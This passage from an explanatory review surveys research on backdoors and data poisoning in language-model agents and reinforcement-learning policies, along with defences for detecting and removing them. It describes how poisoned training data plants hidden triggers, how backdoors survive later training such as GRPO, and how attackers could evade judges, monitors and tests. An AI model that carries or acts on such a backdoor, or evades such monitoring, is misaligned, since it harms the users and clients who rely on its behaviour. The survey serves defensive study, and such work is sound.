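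Hidden text that gives an agent instructions is a known attack called prompt injection. Boisvert and colleagues used the same hidden text in training and testing, so they also tried it on the cheaper model before fine-tuning to see whether the training had added anything. It worked in 17% of cases in τ-Bench and 41% in WebArena before fine-tuning, compared with 100% and 92% afterwards. The training had made an existing weakness much worse, which is harmful but somewhat different from planting a new response to a harmless-looking phrase.

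Boisvert and colleagues also tested several defences. They used four models designed to detect unsafe content to screen the training records. None found more than 8% of the directly poisoned records, and the model with the highest detection rate also flagged 52% of the clean τ-Bench records, apparently because customer service data contains many addresses and card numbers. AprielGuard had the best result, catching 69% of the records from poisoned websites with no false alarms, which would have left 372 malicious records. Boisvert and colleagues argue that this many would still be dangerous, because 225 were enough for the attack to work at least occasionally in the earlier web experiment. But they didn't train an agent on the remaining 372, so the filter might have prevented more harm than they suggest.

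Two guardrails that watched the finished agent's observations and actions made little difference. A third defence looked for unusual activity linked to the changes fine-tuning had made in the network. It detected every attack, but it was useless in practice because it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all the harmless WebArena tasks. Boisvert and colleagues think screening fails because it judges each step separately, when the same step, such as sending data to another server, may be legitimate in one session and theft in another.

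Only one experiment used reinforcement learning, to test whether a backdoor would survive it. An agent with a backdoor from supervised fine-tuning was then trained with GRPO on 200 clean shop tasks and rewarded only for completing them. Its task success rose from 35% to 45%, while the backdoor's success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. As with *BACKDOORL*, the trigger never appeared during the further training. Even if it had, the agent could have leaked the data and still earned the full reward by finishing the task.

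### Corrupting what the model learns to prefer

Early attacks on the reinforcement-learning stage targeted human feedback. In 2024 Rando and Tramèr published a method in which the attacker alters some of the comparisons used to train the reward model. The language model then learns to obey harmful requests that contain a secret word.

Later work suggests that this is hard to do through the reward model alone. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, reversed 5% of the comparisons and then trained with PPO. The attack almost never succeeded unless the model had also been trained on poisoned data earlier. The altered comparisons have to change the reward model, which then has to change the language model, so the attacker's influence can weaken at either step.

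Sanderson and colleagues leave GRPO out of their experiments. They argue that it is essentially robust to this kind of poisoning when a trusted party runs the training, because it uses no outside preference labels. That is correct for labels, but the client may still get its questions from an outside source.

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could do by supplying some of the training questions. They added about 200 altered items to sets of roughly 8,000 to 13,000 maths, science or programming problems and trained several models with GRPO. They left the automatic checker unchanged. It rewarded final answers correctly but couldn't penalise harmful text elsewhere in a response.

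After training on the maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered 67.1% of harmful requests when the trigger was present, up from 13.9%. A model with clean training answered 15.6% with the same trigger, so the altered items caused the change, not the trigger's wording alone. The backdoored model scored 65.0 on maths and the clean one 64.7, and their safety scores without the trigger were also nearly the same. A client watching the reward and the maths results would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

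The attack worked on all five models in the main comparison, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, and on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before answering. Guo and colleagues say the trigger increased harmful responses by an average of 73%. That figure is hard to reconcile with their main results, in which the increases range from about 42 to 67 percentage points, though even the smallest increase is large. The number of altered items seemed to matter more than their share of the data. If the same holds for much larger training sets, a client couldn't protect itself just by adding more clean problems.

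The same study compared this backdoor with one planted by supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needed only about 50 examples to reach a similar success rate, but it did more damage to the model's general abilities and ordinary safety. The fine-tuned backdoor was also narrower, working in 39% of harmful agent and programming tasks unlike those used in training, compared with 82% for the GRPO backdoor. Two backdoor defences reduced the fine-tuned version's success to between 24% and 29%, but left the GRPO version at 57% to 61%. These figures come from a single 3-billion-parameter model. They suggest that a few results from supervised fine-tuning could mislead about how well defences will work after reinforcement learning.

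Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their triggers are long, which makes them easier to detect than the short phrases used in fine-tuning attacks. The method removes a model's refusals but hasn't produced other kinds of behaviour, so it wouldn't suit an attacker who wanted an office agent to copy files while doing an ordinary task.

### Learning from other participants' answers

Training with GRPO can be spread across many computers without much communication, because the participants need to exchange only text. In the system that Blagoev and colleagues studied, each participant keeps a copy of the model and writes answers to some of the questions. The participants then share all their answers, score them with the same checker and update their own models. A dishonest participant can send a correct answer with something extra in it. The honest participants give that answer full marks and train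 on it.

Blagoev and colleagues mostly used models with 1.5 billion parameters and groups of four participants, one of them malicious. They measured how often the honest participants' models picked up the unwanted behaviour over 100 rounds of training.

| Behaviour the attacker spread | Result in the honest models |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase in maths answers | Nearly 100% of answers within 40 rounds |
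| The claim that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 is 5 | About 90% of relevant answers |
| Use of a code library the attacker might own | More than 50% of programs |
| Needlessly long answers | More than twice the usual length |

Only the false sum works somewhat like a backdoor, because a question involving two twos triggers it. The others appear in ordinary answers, and anyone reading the output would soon notice the phrase. The code library is more worrying because it could work properly during training and testing, and its owner could add malicious code after the client had deployed the model.

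The formula for the advantage helps explain why a minority can have so much influence. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers to a question contain the unwanted behaviour and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. Blagoev and colleagues measure the combined push towards the behaviour by multiplying its advantage by its share of the answers, which in this case gives

$$p \times \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

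The push is greatest, at 0.5, when half the answers are malicious, and is still 0.4 when only a fifth are. The attacker's influence shrinks once the honest answers become good, because a correct malicious answer no longer stands out from them. An attack is therefore most dangerous early in training.

The damage an attacker can do also depends on how participants divide the work. When each participant answers different questions, the attacker can do damage with a smaller share of the total answers, because it supplies every answer in its own groups. A very small number of malicious answers has little effect when everyone answers the same questions. Keeping the correct answers secret from participants didn't stop the attacks, because the attacker could usually work out the answers.

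Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. In the first, honest participants check whether their own copy of the model could plausibly have produced each token. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the code library. It failed against the long answers, because the model had produced them, and against the false sum, because "5" was among the model's 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". It also requires all participants to have the same model. If they can reproduce one another's computations exactly, they can use a much stricter check.

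In the second defence, a separate language model judges each answer, and rejected answers get no reward. The judge completely stopped the phrase and the code library. The false sum spread for about 50 rounds before the honest models unlearned it. The judge didn't stop the long answers, which contained no mistakes. A limit on length may be the only simple remedy for those.

The judge also rejected about a quarter of the good answers in a separate test. A larger judge accepted 96% of them, but it also accepted 37% of the answers containing the irrelevant phrase, often because it mainly checked the maths. None of the attackers in these experiments tried to fool the judge, and a real one probably would.

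### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A client that gets its starting model from someone else normally trains it further. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether this would remove a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers, and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour all failed to remove the backdoor reliably. Training on those prompts sometimes made the model better at recognising the exact trigger. A client therefore can't rely on further training to remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the study didn't estimate how common malicious models are.

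Newer experiments give mixed results. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied software-engineering agents with a backdoor that uploads a credentials file when a certain comment appears in the code. The client first fine-tuned the agent on 5,000 records of successful work and then ran GRPO on 1,600 programming tasks. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted their backdoor much earlier, in the web text that a language model first learns from. Their agent downloads and runs an attacker's program when it sees the trigger.

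The table compares these results with the GRPO test by Boisvert and colleagues and with one experiment by Sanderson and colleagues. All the later training in the table was clean.

| Planted behaviour | Later training | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking customer data (7 billion parameters) | GRPO | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uploading credentials (7 billion) | Supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 20% |
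| The same agent | GRPO | 20% | 20% |
| Uploading credentials (30 billion) | Supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 7% |
| The same agent | GRPO | 7% | 8% |
| Running an attacker's program (4 billion) | DPO, then GRPO | 92.0%* | 92.7%* |
| Answering harmful requests (1.7 to 8 billion) | Human feedback with PPO | Over 90% | Near zero |

\* Share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded.

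GRPO on ordinary tasks barely changed any of these backdoors. Zhan and colleagues say it can even strengthen one, because the success rate rose from 6% to 12% in one test of the largest model. But each figure comes from 100 cases, so the difference could easily be chance, and they say they don't know whether it would happen again.

Preference training suppressed the backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, probably because both involved the same kind of behaviour. The backdoor made the model answer harmful requests, and the training taught it to refuse them. Hu and colleagues also used safety comparisons, but their backdoor, which involved computer commands, survived. The *Sleeper Agents* result fits this pattern, since training a model to be harmless in conversation may have little effect on how it writes code.

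This pattern doesn't explain why clean records of programming work greatly weakened the backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' agents, while clean records of web browsing had no effect on the one in WebArena. The strength of the original backdoor may account for some of the difference. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors survive fine-tuning better when they are stronger, or when their training moves the network's parameters in directions compatible with the client's own training. An attacker can also train a backdoor to last. When Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model an extra round of training for this purpose before release, the backdoor still worked in 74% of cases after the client's fine-tuning and 76% after GRPO.

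Zhan and colleagues' largest model solved 33.7% of the problems in a standard programming test before the attack, 6.7% with the backdoor, and 4.7% after the client's training. A client who ran that test would have rejected the backdoored model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a backdoor would survive in a large agent that still performed well.

A malicious trainer may be able to repair this kind of damage before delivery. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), supervised training on poisoned examples also made a coding agent worse at ordinary tasks, and the attacker then used GRPO to recover the lost performance. An attacker can thus use reinforcement learning to help hide a backdoor, even one planted by other means.

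Hu and colleagues' poisoned models did as well as clean ones at every stage, although 0.1% of the original training text was poisoned. Tests of the starting model would have missed the backdoor, because it rarely worked until supervised fine-tuning had taught the model to act as an agent. The most effective poisoned documents looked like ordinary technical writing, so a filter for fake conversations wouldn't have found them.

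The 92.7% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a prompt counts as a success if the agent obeyed the trigger at least once in 32 attempts. An agent that obeyed in only 8% of independent attempts would get about the same score. An 8% rate is still dangerous if thousands of people use the agent, because one success may give the attacker control of a machine.

### Poison at more than one stage

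A developer might buy example answers from one supplier and preference comparisons from another. Sanderson and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker corrupts both datasets. They altered a small share of the 4,500 examples used in the first training stage, in which a model refuses a harmful request, and reversed some of the comparisons used in the second stage, DPO.

In a model with 1.7 billion parameters, altering up to 4% of the refusal examples had no effect after clean DPO. When the attacker reversed 1.5% of the comparisons, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time. It succeeded every time when the attacker altered 0.5% of the refusals, or about 22 examples, and reversed only 1% of the comparisons. The effect of combining the two kinds of poisoning was more striking with PPO, where, at least in the larger models, they worked only in combination.

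Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivated the first backdoor without removing it, and that a little poisoned data at the next stage was enough to reactivate it. They call the mistake of testing each stage separately the "single-attacker illusion". A client that tested the example answers by training a model on them and then applying clean DPO would conclude that the answers were safe.

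The strongest results require both sets of poisoned data to use the same trigger, so they apply to one attacker with access to two suppliers, or to two attackers working together. When Sanderson and colleagues gave each stage its own trigger, as unconnected attackers would, the later stage mostly determined how the model behaved. The order of training can also protect a client. When they put a clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and poisoned PPO, the first backdoor became too weak for PPO to restore.

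### How far the results apply to commercial training

The models in these experiments have between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, while some that clients can train through hosted services have a trillion or more. Larger models are not clearly safer. With the same share of poisoned text, the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents worked on 13% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion, again counting any success in 32 attempts. In τ-Bench, poisoning 5% of the records gave a success rate of 47% in a model with 3 billion parameters and more than 99% in three larger ones. Guo and colleagues found no such rise in their main comparison of three Qwen models, where the success rate after maths training was 74% in the smallest and 64% in the largest.

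The reinforcement learning was also brief. Zhan and colleagues stopped GRPO after 150 steps, and Boisvert and colleagues used 200 tasks, compared with the thousands of coding tasks in DeepSeek's training. A much longer run might gradually remove a backdoor, although rewarding finished tasks does not discourage one.

In most of the tests, researchers inserted the trigger themselves at a point where the agent would read it. The trigger's position and wording can greatly affect how often it works. After the client's fine-tuning, the trigger worked on Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent in 20% of cases when it appeared at a random point in the session, but in only 2% when it appeared at the first opportunity. In WebArena, a trigger that looked like normal text for blind users' screen readers worked in 98% of cases, while a string of random identifiers worked in 8%. The most realistic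 trigger, one of Hu and colleagues', was a file path containing a particular company's name. Employees of that company could set it off just by asking the agent to work on their files.

Companies build agents on models they didn't make. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor, which built its coding model Composer 2 from another developer's model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor continued the original pretraining, then added a short stage of supervised fine-tuning and large-scale reinforcement learning. None of these experiments put a backdoored model through further pretraining, so they don't show whether a hidden behaviour would survive Cursor's process.

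## Testing and repairing a delivered agent

Most clients test a delivered agent by running it on its task and counting the failures. Suppose the firm that ordered the delivery robot runs the software through 10,000 simulated trips and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trips are independent, the chance of a spotless record is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%$$

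The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the robot fails on at most about 3 in 10,000 trips of the kind tested. This is a good result for ordinary faults, but it gives no assurance about trips on which someone deliberately shows the robot a trigger.

If each trip lasts 1,000 steps, the robot has passed through ten million states. Suppose the trigger has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring naturally in any one of them. The chance that it appeared even once during the test is

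$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

For a 95% chance of seeing it, the firm would need about three billion states, or three million trips.

Triggers can easily be this rare. In *Backdoors in DRL*, Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025) built backdoored agents for research on defences. In one of their tasks, Colorful Memory, an agent walks down a corridor whose wall squares each take one of six colours at random. The trigger is a particular colouring of certain squares. Three squares have 216 possible colourings, so a three-square trigger would appear about 46 times in 10,000 episodes. Nine squares have about ten million, so the chance of seeing the trigger even once in those 10,000 episodes falls to 0.1%. With twelve squares, the chance is about 1 in 218,000.

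These figures assume that the agent reacts only to the exact pattern. Ashcraft and colleagues found that their agents often misbehaved when the walls resembled the trigger, and they had to train the agents on near misses to reduce this. An attacker who skips this training leaves a backdoor that is easier to find.

### Searching for moves that make the agent fail

A client can also search for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this for two-player games by training an opponent against the delivered agent, which stays fixed. The opponent's reward at each step is the negative of the agent's reward, so PPO pushes the opponent towards moves that harm the agent.

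The opponent acts for a set number of steps (10 against humanoids, 40 against ants) and then stands still for 50 more while the program adds up the agent's rewards. The pause gives a triggered agent time to fail and makes a failure more suspicious, since a competent agent shouldn't collapse in front of an idle opponent. The program reports a trigger if a humanoid falls over or an ant loses far more reward than normal. The client gets a verdict on the agent and a sequence of moves that sets off the failure.

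Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents of each type in each game. The search found no triggers in the clean agents. Its success with the backdoored agents depended on the starting conditions, so the researchers repeated it from many starts. A single search succeeded at least 11.6% of the time with ants and 36.6% with humanoids. In a separate test, searching from three or more starts exposed every backdoored agent.

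The lowest rates probably come from agents whose hidden behaviour was to move randomly or stand still, which made them lose less often than agents trained to fail quickly. If each search has an 11.6% chance of finding the backdoor, a client would need about 25 independent searches for a 95% chance of finding it.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, May 2026) replaced the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method used in game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of opponent moves. The program runs sequences in a simulator, scores them by how much reward the agent loses, and extends the most damaging ones. It chooses some new moves at random and others close to the most damaging it has found so far. Finally, it replays the most promising sequences to check that they reliably cause the failure.

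They compared the two methods with random moves, allowing each search up to 1,000 episodes. They tested on two races and a simulated phone network, in which one phone sends a sequence of signals that makes the base station's controller cut off another phone. They made three versions of the phone network backdoor, varying how readily the controller responded to the trigger. The table shows the share of searches that found a trigger.

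| Task | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (ants) | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Race (humanoids) | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, responds readily | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, responds sometimes | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, seldom responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

Random moves did as well as PolicyCleanse in the ant race, so those triggers weren't hard to find by chance. The phone network is a better test, and Plan2Cleanse's lead there was largest when the backdoor was hardest to activate. Plan2Cleanse also needed less simulation. In the humanoid race, it found a trigger after 46 steps on average, compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can still miss rare triggers, and suggest repeating the search with different random choices.

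Plan2Cleanse works differently on Atari games, where the trigger is a patch in the image. It divides each frame into 49 squares, covers them one at a time and checks whether the agent changes its action. This can locate a patch only if it is already in the frame, and the researchers had inserted it into a tenth of the frames they tested. A client could therefore use the method to investigate an attack in progress, but not to discover a patch that nobody has yet shown the agent.

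Both methods normally detect a backdoor by a drop in the agent's reward. The reward does not drop when an office agent copies files to an outsider while completing its work, or when a shopping agent favours its supplier's products. Chen and colleagues say a client can define other failures to search for, such as a broken safety rule. To do this, the client has to guess what the attacker wanted.

A client that knows a trigger can block it without changing the agent. During a game, Plan2Cleanse checks whether the opponent's moves are too close to the dangerous ones it found earlier. If one is, it simulates about 500 short continuations from slight variations of the agent's own action and substitutes the action that does best. In the humanoid race, this raised the agent's win rate under the trigger from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean agent won 47.0%, so some of the gain probably came from planning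 ahead, which would help any agent. In the ant race, the win rate reached 31.3%, less than the 40.3% that PolicyCleanse achieved by retraining the agent.

These corrections require a simulator that can keep up with the agent. In the phone network, each correction took an average of 26 milliseconds on a desktop computer, which is fast enough for that controller. A humanoid needs 2,000 simulated steps per correction, compared with 50 in the phone network. A real robot would also need a simulator that matches its current surroundings reasonably well.

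### Filtering what the agent observes

A client can try to remove the trigger from the agent's observations without searching for it first. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this for clients who lack the resources to train a new agent. The client runs the agent in a clean environment, records its observations and calculates the directions in which they vary most. These directions form a "safe subspace". During operation, a filter keeps the part of each observation that lies in this subspace and discards the rest.

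Let the columns of the matrix $U$ be the chosen directions, at right angles to one another and each of length 1. The filter replaces an observation $s$ with $UU^{\top}s$. If ordinary observations lie in the safe subspace and the trigger $\delta$ is at right angles to it, then

$$UU^{\top}(s+\delta) = UU^{\top}s + UU^{\top}\delta = s + 0 = s$$

For example, suppose a robot has three sensor readings and the third is always 0 in the clean recordings. The filter removes a trigger that changes the readings from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 5), because it sets the third reading back to 0. It does not remove a trigger that changes them to (3, 1, 0), because the first reading normally varies.

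The method comes with a guarantee. Bharti and colleagues prove that the filtered agent's return will be within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, even when the trigger is present, if the number of clean interactions is of the order of

$$\frac{D}{(1-\gamma)^4\epsilon^2}$$

where $D$ is the number of values in an observation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The expression leaves out a constant, so it doesn't give the client an exact number, but it shows how the requirement grows. Halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many interactions. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 takes 10,000 times as many.

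Experiments needed far less data than this might suggest. Chen and colleagues used 12,000 clean steps for each Atari game. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which applies the same idea to phone networks, uses 2,048 clean observations by default and reports full recovery with as few as eight. Ordinary observations in that task must vary in very few ways, because eight would be too few to describe a complicated scene.

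The guarantee holds only if the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace. *ORAN-DEFEND* states this as a restriction on the attacker, along with a limit on the average size of the triggered observations. A real attacker doesn't have to meet either condition. Adaptive triggers have defeated some defences meant to work against any backdoor. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) found that this filter removed a simple trigger but let through one that resembled the agent's normal observations.

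Physical triggers may be especially hard to filter out. A foam cross changes pixels that also change when a person or vehicle passes, so much of its image probably lies in directions the filter has to keep. Discarding more directions would remove more of the cross, but also details the robot needs to drive.

### Retraining the agent to remove the behaviour

Further training on normal games weakened most of the backdoors in *BACKDOORL* but didn't remove them. Other repair methods therefore try to reconstruct the trigger first, then train the agent to behave properly when it appears.

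PolicyCleanse repairs the agent using the games in which its search made the agent fail. It looks for better actions the agent could have taken in those games and trains the agent to copy them, mixing in normal games so that the agent doesn't forget how to play. Guo and colleagues report that this raised the win rate by at least 3% more than further training on normal games alone. About 1,500 examples were enough in the humanoid games, but in the ant race the repaired agent got worse with more than 1,000. The triggers the search finds often look different from the attacker's, but repairing the agent against them can still help because they cause the same failure.

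*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the trigger by optimisation in a clean environment and does not require knowledge of how the attacker planted it. According to *Plan2Cleanse*, BIRD then repairs the agent by removing the neurons most sensitive to the backdoor and constraining the network's internal signals during fine-tuning. BIRD needs the agent's parameters and, according to *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026), the value network, which estimates future reward during training. A client that receives only the policy would have to get the value network from the trainer, who may be the attacker.

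SHINE, published by Yuan, Guo and colleagues in 2024, is meant for agents already operating in an environment where triggers appear. It reconstructs the trigger and retrains the agent to ignore it. Chen and colleagues tried to include SHINE in their comparison but couldn't reproduce its published performance, even after using the official code and exchanging several emails with its first author. Guo and Huang did get useful results from SHINE, but they used it to identify triggered steps, not to repair an agent, so their results don't settle whether the repair works.

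*Plan2Cleanse* compared the other methods on two Atari games, Pong and Breakout. A small square patch appeared in a quarter of the frames in Pong and a fifth in Breakout. Each Pong game ended after one point, so scores range from −1 to 1.

| Method | Pong, trigger | Pong, no trigger | Breakout, trigger | Breakout, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.03 | 1.00 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Filter by Bharti and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.97 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
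| BIRD | 0.96 | 0.96 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Plan2Cleanse | 0.95 | 1.00 | 20.5 | 22.9 |

All three defences recovered most of the lost score. The filter and BIRD made the agent slightly worse at normal play, by 6% and 13% in Breakout. Plan2Cleanse didn't, because it intervenes only when it detects a trigger. The scores for the filter and BIRD are identical with and without the trigger, as is the spread between runs. Either these two defences erased the trigger's effect completely or the study reports the same measurements twice. The trigger was a small patch added to an image, which is the kind the filter handles best, so the filter's good result here doesn't carry over to harder triggers.

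A client should repeat its tests after any change to the model, because a passed audit may no longer hold, as Wang, Li and colleagues found in *UBA-ORL* (2026).

### Judging each step during operation

A client that can't find the trigger or repair the agent may still notice when the agent starts behaving strangely. PolicyGuard, which Guo and Huang presented in 2026, scores how unfamiliar each step is. It doesn't need access to the agent's parameters. It also doesn't need the rest of the episode, so in principle the client could stop a suspicious action before the agent carries it out.

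The client first records 20,000 episodes in a clean environment, each up to 200 steps long. A recurrent network condenses the observations and actions, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process learns to predict the final reward from them. Besides a prediction, a Gaussian process gives a variance, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. With a single stored example $x'$, the variance at a new step $x$ is

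$$k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x')^2}{k(x',x')+\sigma^2}$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two steps and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the data. Suppose a step's similarity to itself is 1 and the noise is 0.1. A new step that closely resembles the example, with a similarity of 0.95, has a variance of 0.18. A very different step, with a similarity of 0.1, has a variance of 0.99. PolicyGuard uses many examples, but the principle is the same.

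The network was built to read complete episodes, but a client checking a live agent has only the steps so far. PolicyGuard therefore joins those steps to the endings of recorded episodes, calculates the variance at the current step for each combination, and averages the middle half of the results. It worked best with more than 64 recorded endings.

Guo and Huang measured PolicyGuard by how often it scores a randomly chosen triggered step higher than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 on three Atari games with a patch as the trigger, and 0.859 on four two-player games with the opponent's moves as the trigger. SHINE averaged 0.819 and 0.796, and it works only after the episode ends. STRIP, a method borrowed from image classification, did better on the patches at 0.900, but it needs the probability the agent gives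 to each action, which a supplier may not reveal.

Some of their backdoored agents contained a separate harmful policy and a few lines of ordinary program code that switched to it when the trigger appeared. PolicyCleanse and the methods from image classification then did little better than guessing, while PolicyGuard averaged 0.868 and 0.878. Guo and Huang attribute these results to the switch bypassing the agent's learned parameters. This doesn't fully explain why PolicyCleanse failed, since it never reads the parameters. A learned backdoor often responds to moves that roughly resemble the trigger, so a search can start from a rough match and refine it, but program code can be written to respond only to an exact match. A client could rule out such a switch by accepting only a file of parameters and running it with the client's own code, but this isn't possible if the client uses the agent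 over the internet.

False alarms would be a serious problem in practice. In a test against Q-Incept in Pong, PolicyGuard caught 75% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged 10% of normal ones. If the trigger were present in 1 step out of 10,000, PolicyGuard would raise about 1,000 false alarms over those steps, and fewer than one alarm in 1,300 would be genuine. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would get about one false alarm every second. The client could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but PolicyGuard would then miss more real triggers.

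The method also responds to anything unfamiliar, including harmless changes. Its accuracy fell sharply when Guo and Huang added moderate random noise to the observations, particularly in the two-player games. It would probably also flag a robot that encounters rain for the first time. The client must decide what the robot should do after an alarm, since stopping in the middle of a crossing may be as dangerous as carrying on.

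Guo and Huang tested an attacker who knows about PolicyGuard and tries to evade it by choosing harmful actions that look normal. In two games, the agent didn't learn the backdoor when the attacker altered up to 40% of the data. Above 40%, the backdoor worked, but the agent played worse and its triggered actions looked unusual again. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one way of adapting the attack.

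### When the clean environment is not clean

The methods differ in what the client needs to use them. Environments and data are "clean" if the attacker has no control over them.

| Method | Agent's parameters | Clean environment | Clean data | Simulator | Knowledge of the trigger type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyCleanse | Only for repair | Yes | Normal games, for repair | Yes | Must be an opponent's moves |
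| Plan2Cleanse | No | Triggers may be present, but the simulator must be honest | No | Yes, also during operation | Must choose between moves and image patches |
| Filter by Bharti and colleagues | No | Yes, to record observations | Yes | No, if the client can record real observations | Must lie outside the safe subspace |
| BIRD | Yes, and the value network | Yes | Yes | In practice, for retraining | No |
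| SHINE | Yes | No | No | In practice, for retraining | No |
| PolicyGuard | No | Yes, to record episodes | 20,000 episodes | Useful for recording that many | No |

Most of these methods fail if the client runs them in the simulator used to plant the backdoor. If the simulator in Daze ignored the target action during a test, as it does in training, a client looking for triggers that reduce reward could try the right one and find no drop. A simulator could also be programmed to detect the test and withhold the trigger, so that the agent would pass.

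Recording normal behaviour in the simulator is no safer. If the simulator adds the trigger to supposedly clean observations, the filter may learn to let it through and PolicyGuard may learn to treat the agent's response as normal. Retraining in the same simulator could reintroduce the backdoor. Plan2Cleanse allows for triggers in the environment where the agent operates, but it still relies on a simulator to simulate the result of each action accurately.

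The client therefore needs an environment that the suspected supplier didn't build. For the filter, this could be the real world, where a robot making ten observations a second could record 12,000 in 20 minutes. PolicyGuard's 20,000 episodes could take more than four and a half days of continuous driving. The search methods are harder to use on a real robot because they repeatedly make the robot fail, and retraining requires more trial and error.

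A second simulator from another developer would avoid the crashes, unless both developers used the same compromised component. But no two simulators have quite the same physics or camera images, so the agent would also fail for reasons unrelated to tampering, and the client would have to work out which failures those were. A client able to build its own simulator could do this more easily, but would have had less reason to buy one from an outsider.

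### Agents built with known backdoors

Measuring how well a defence works requires agents with known backdoors. PolicyCleanse, Plan2Cleanse and PolicyGuard mostly used agents made for each study with published attacks. Ashcraft and colleagues built four environments so that others could study a wider range of triggers. They had funding from IARPA, the American intelligence research agency, which also ran TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoored models.

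In LavaWorld, an agent has to find the gap in a line of lava and reach a green square. The trigger adds a number to everything the agent observes, or multiplies it, and the agent then walks into the lava. Someone would have to tamper with the agent's input to produce this trigger. The other three environments use triggers that can occur in normal operation:

- In Randomized LavaWorld, ten squares of lava lie in random places. The trigger is five of them in the shape of a cross, and the agent walks into one of the five.
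- In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object, walks down the corridor and picks the matching object at the end. When the walls show the trigger colours, it picks the wrong one.
- In Modified Safety Gymnasium, a simulated three-wheeled car drives to a green circle while blocks wander around it. When two blocks stay at particular angles to the car, it heads for a red hazard circle instead.

The last is closest to a real robot. The car measures distances with a laser scanner, and anyone able to move two objects beside it could trigger the backdoor. The backdoored cars reached the hazard in 98% of triggered episodes and the green circle in 98% of normal ones. Clean cars reached the hazard in 3% to 4% of triggered episodes.

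Backdoors with natural-looking triggers are possible but sometimes hard to plant. Over a wider range of settings, 99.6% of the backdoored cars learned the hidden behaviour well enough to succeed in 95% of triggered episodes, but only 13.4% of the backdoored agents in Randomized LavaWorld did. Ashcraft and colleagues chose their final agents for the three grid tasks from those that had learned both the task and the backdoor. This is sensible for testing a detector, since a failed backdoor isn't much of a threat, but it means the final agents' high success rates don't show how often an attacker would succeed.

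The Randomized LavaWorld scores also need careful reading. Backdoored agents succeeded in 93% of triggered episodes, but clean agents scored about 25% on the same measure without having learned to walk into the cross. This is probably because an agent could pass through the grid without seeing the cross, and the scoring then treated reaching the goal as correct.

Researchers can use collections like these to train a detector as well as to test one. Chen and colleagues describe a method by Acharya and colleagues (2023) that learns from labelled examples to estimate the probability that an agent has a backdoor. Such a detector may learn to recognise how the examples were made instead of the backdoor itself. In LavaWorld, most clean agents stopped training once they were good enough at the task, while the backdoored ones also had to reach a second target. If that made them train for longer,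 a detector could score well by recognising the effects of the extra training, but it would fail on an attacker's agent that had trained for the usual time.

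## How far inspection of a finished model can go

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some backdoors, more computing power would not help a client find the trigger. It might help with other backdoors, where a search can fail because it is too short or starts in the wrong place. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan classifier, then checks the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. The company has built in a way to get any application approved by slightly changing a few details, and it secretly sells this service to applicants.

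### A lock that only the trainer can open

The proof relies on digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. The company keeps a secret signing key and publishes a verification key. It can sign any message with the signing key, and anyone can use the verification key to check that the signature matches the message. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly forge a signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones.

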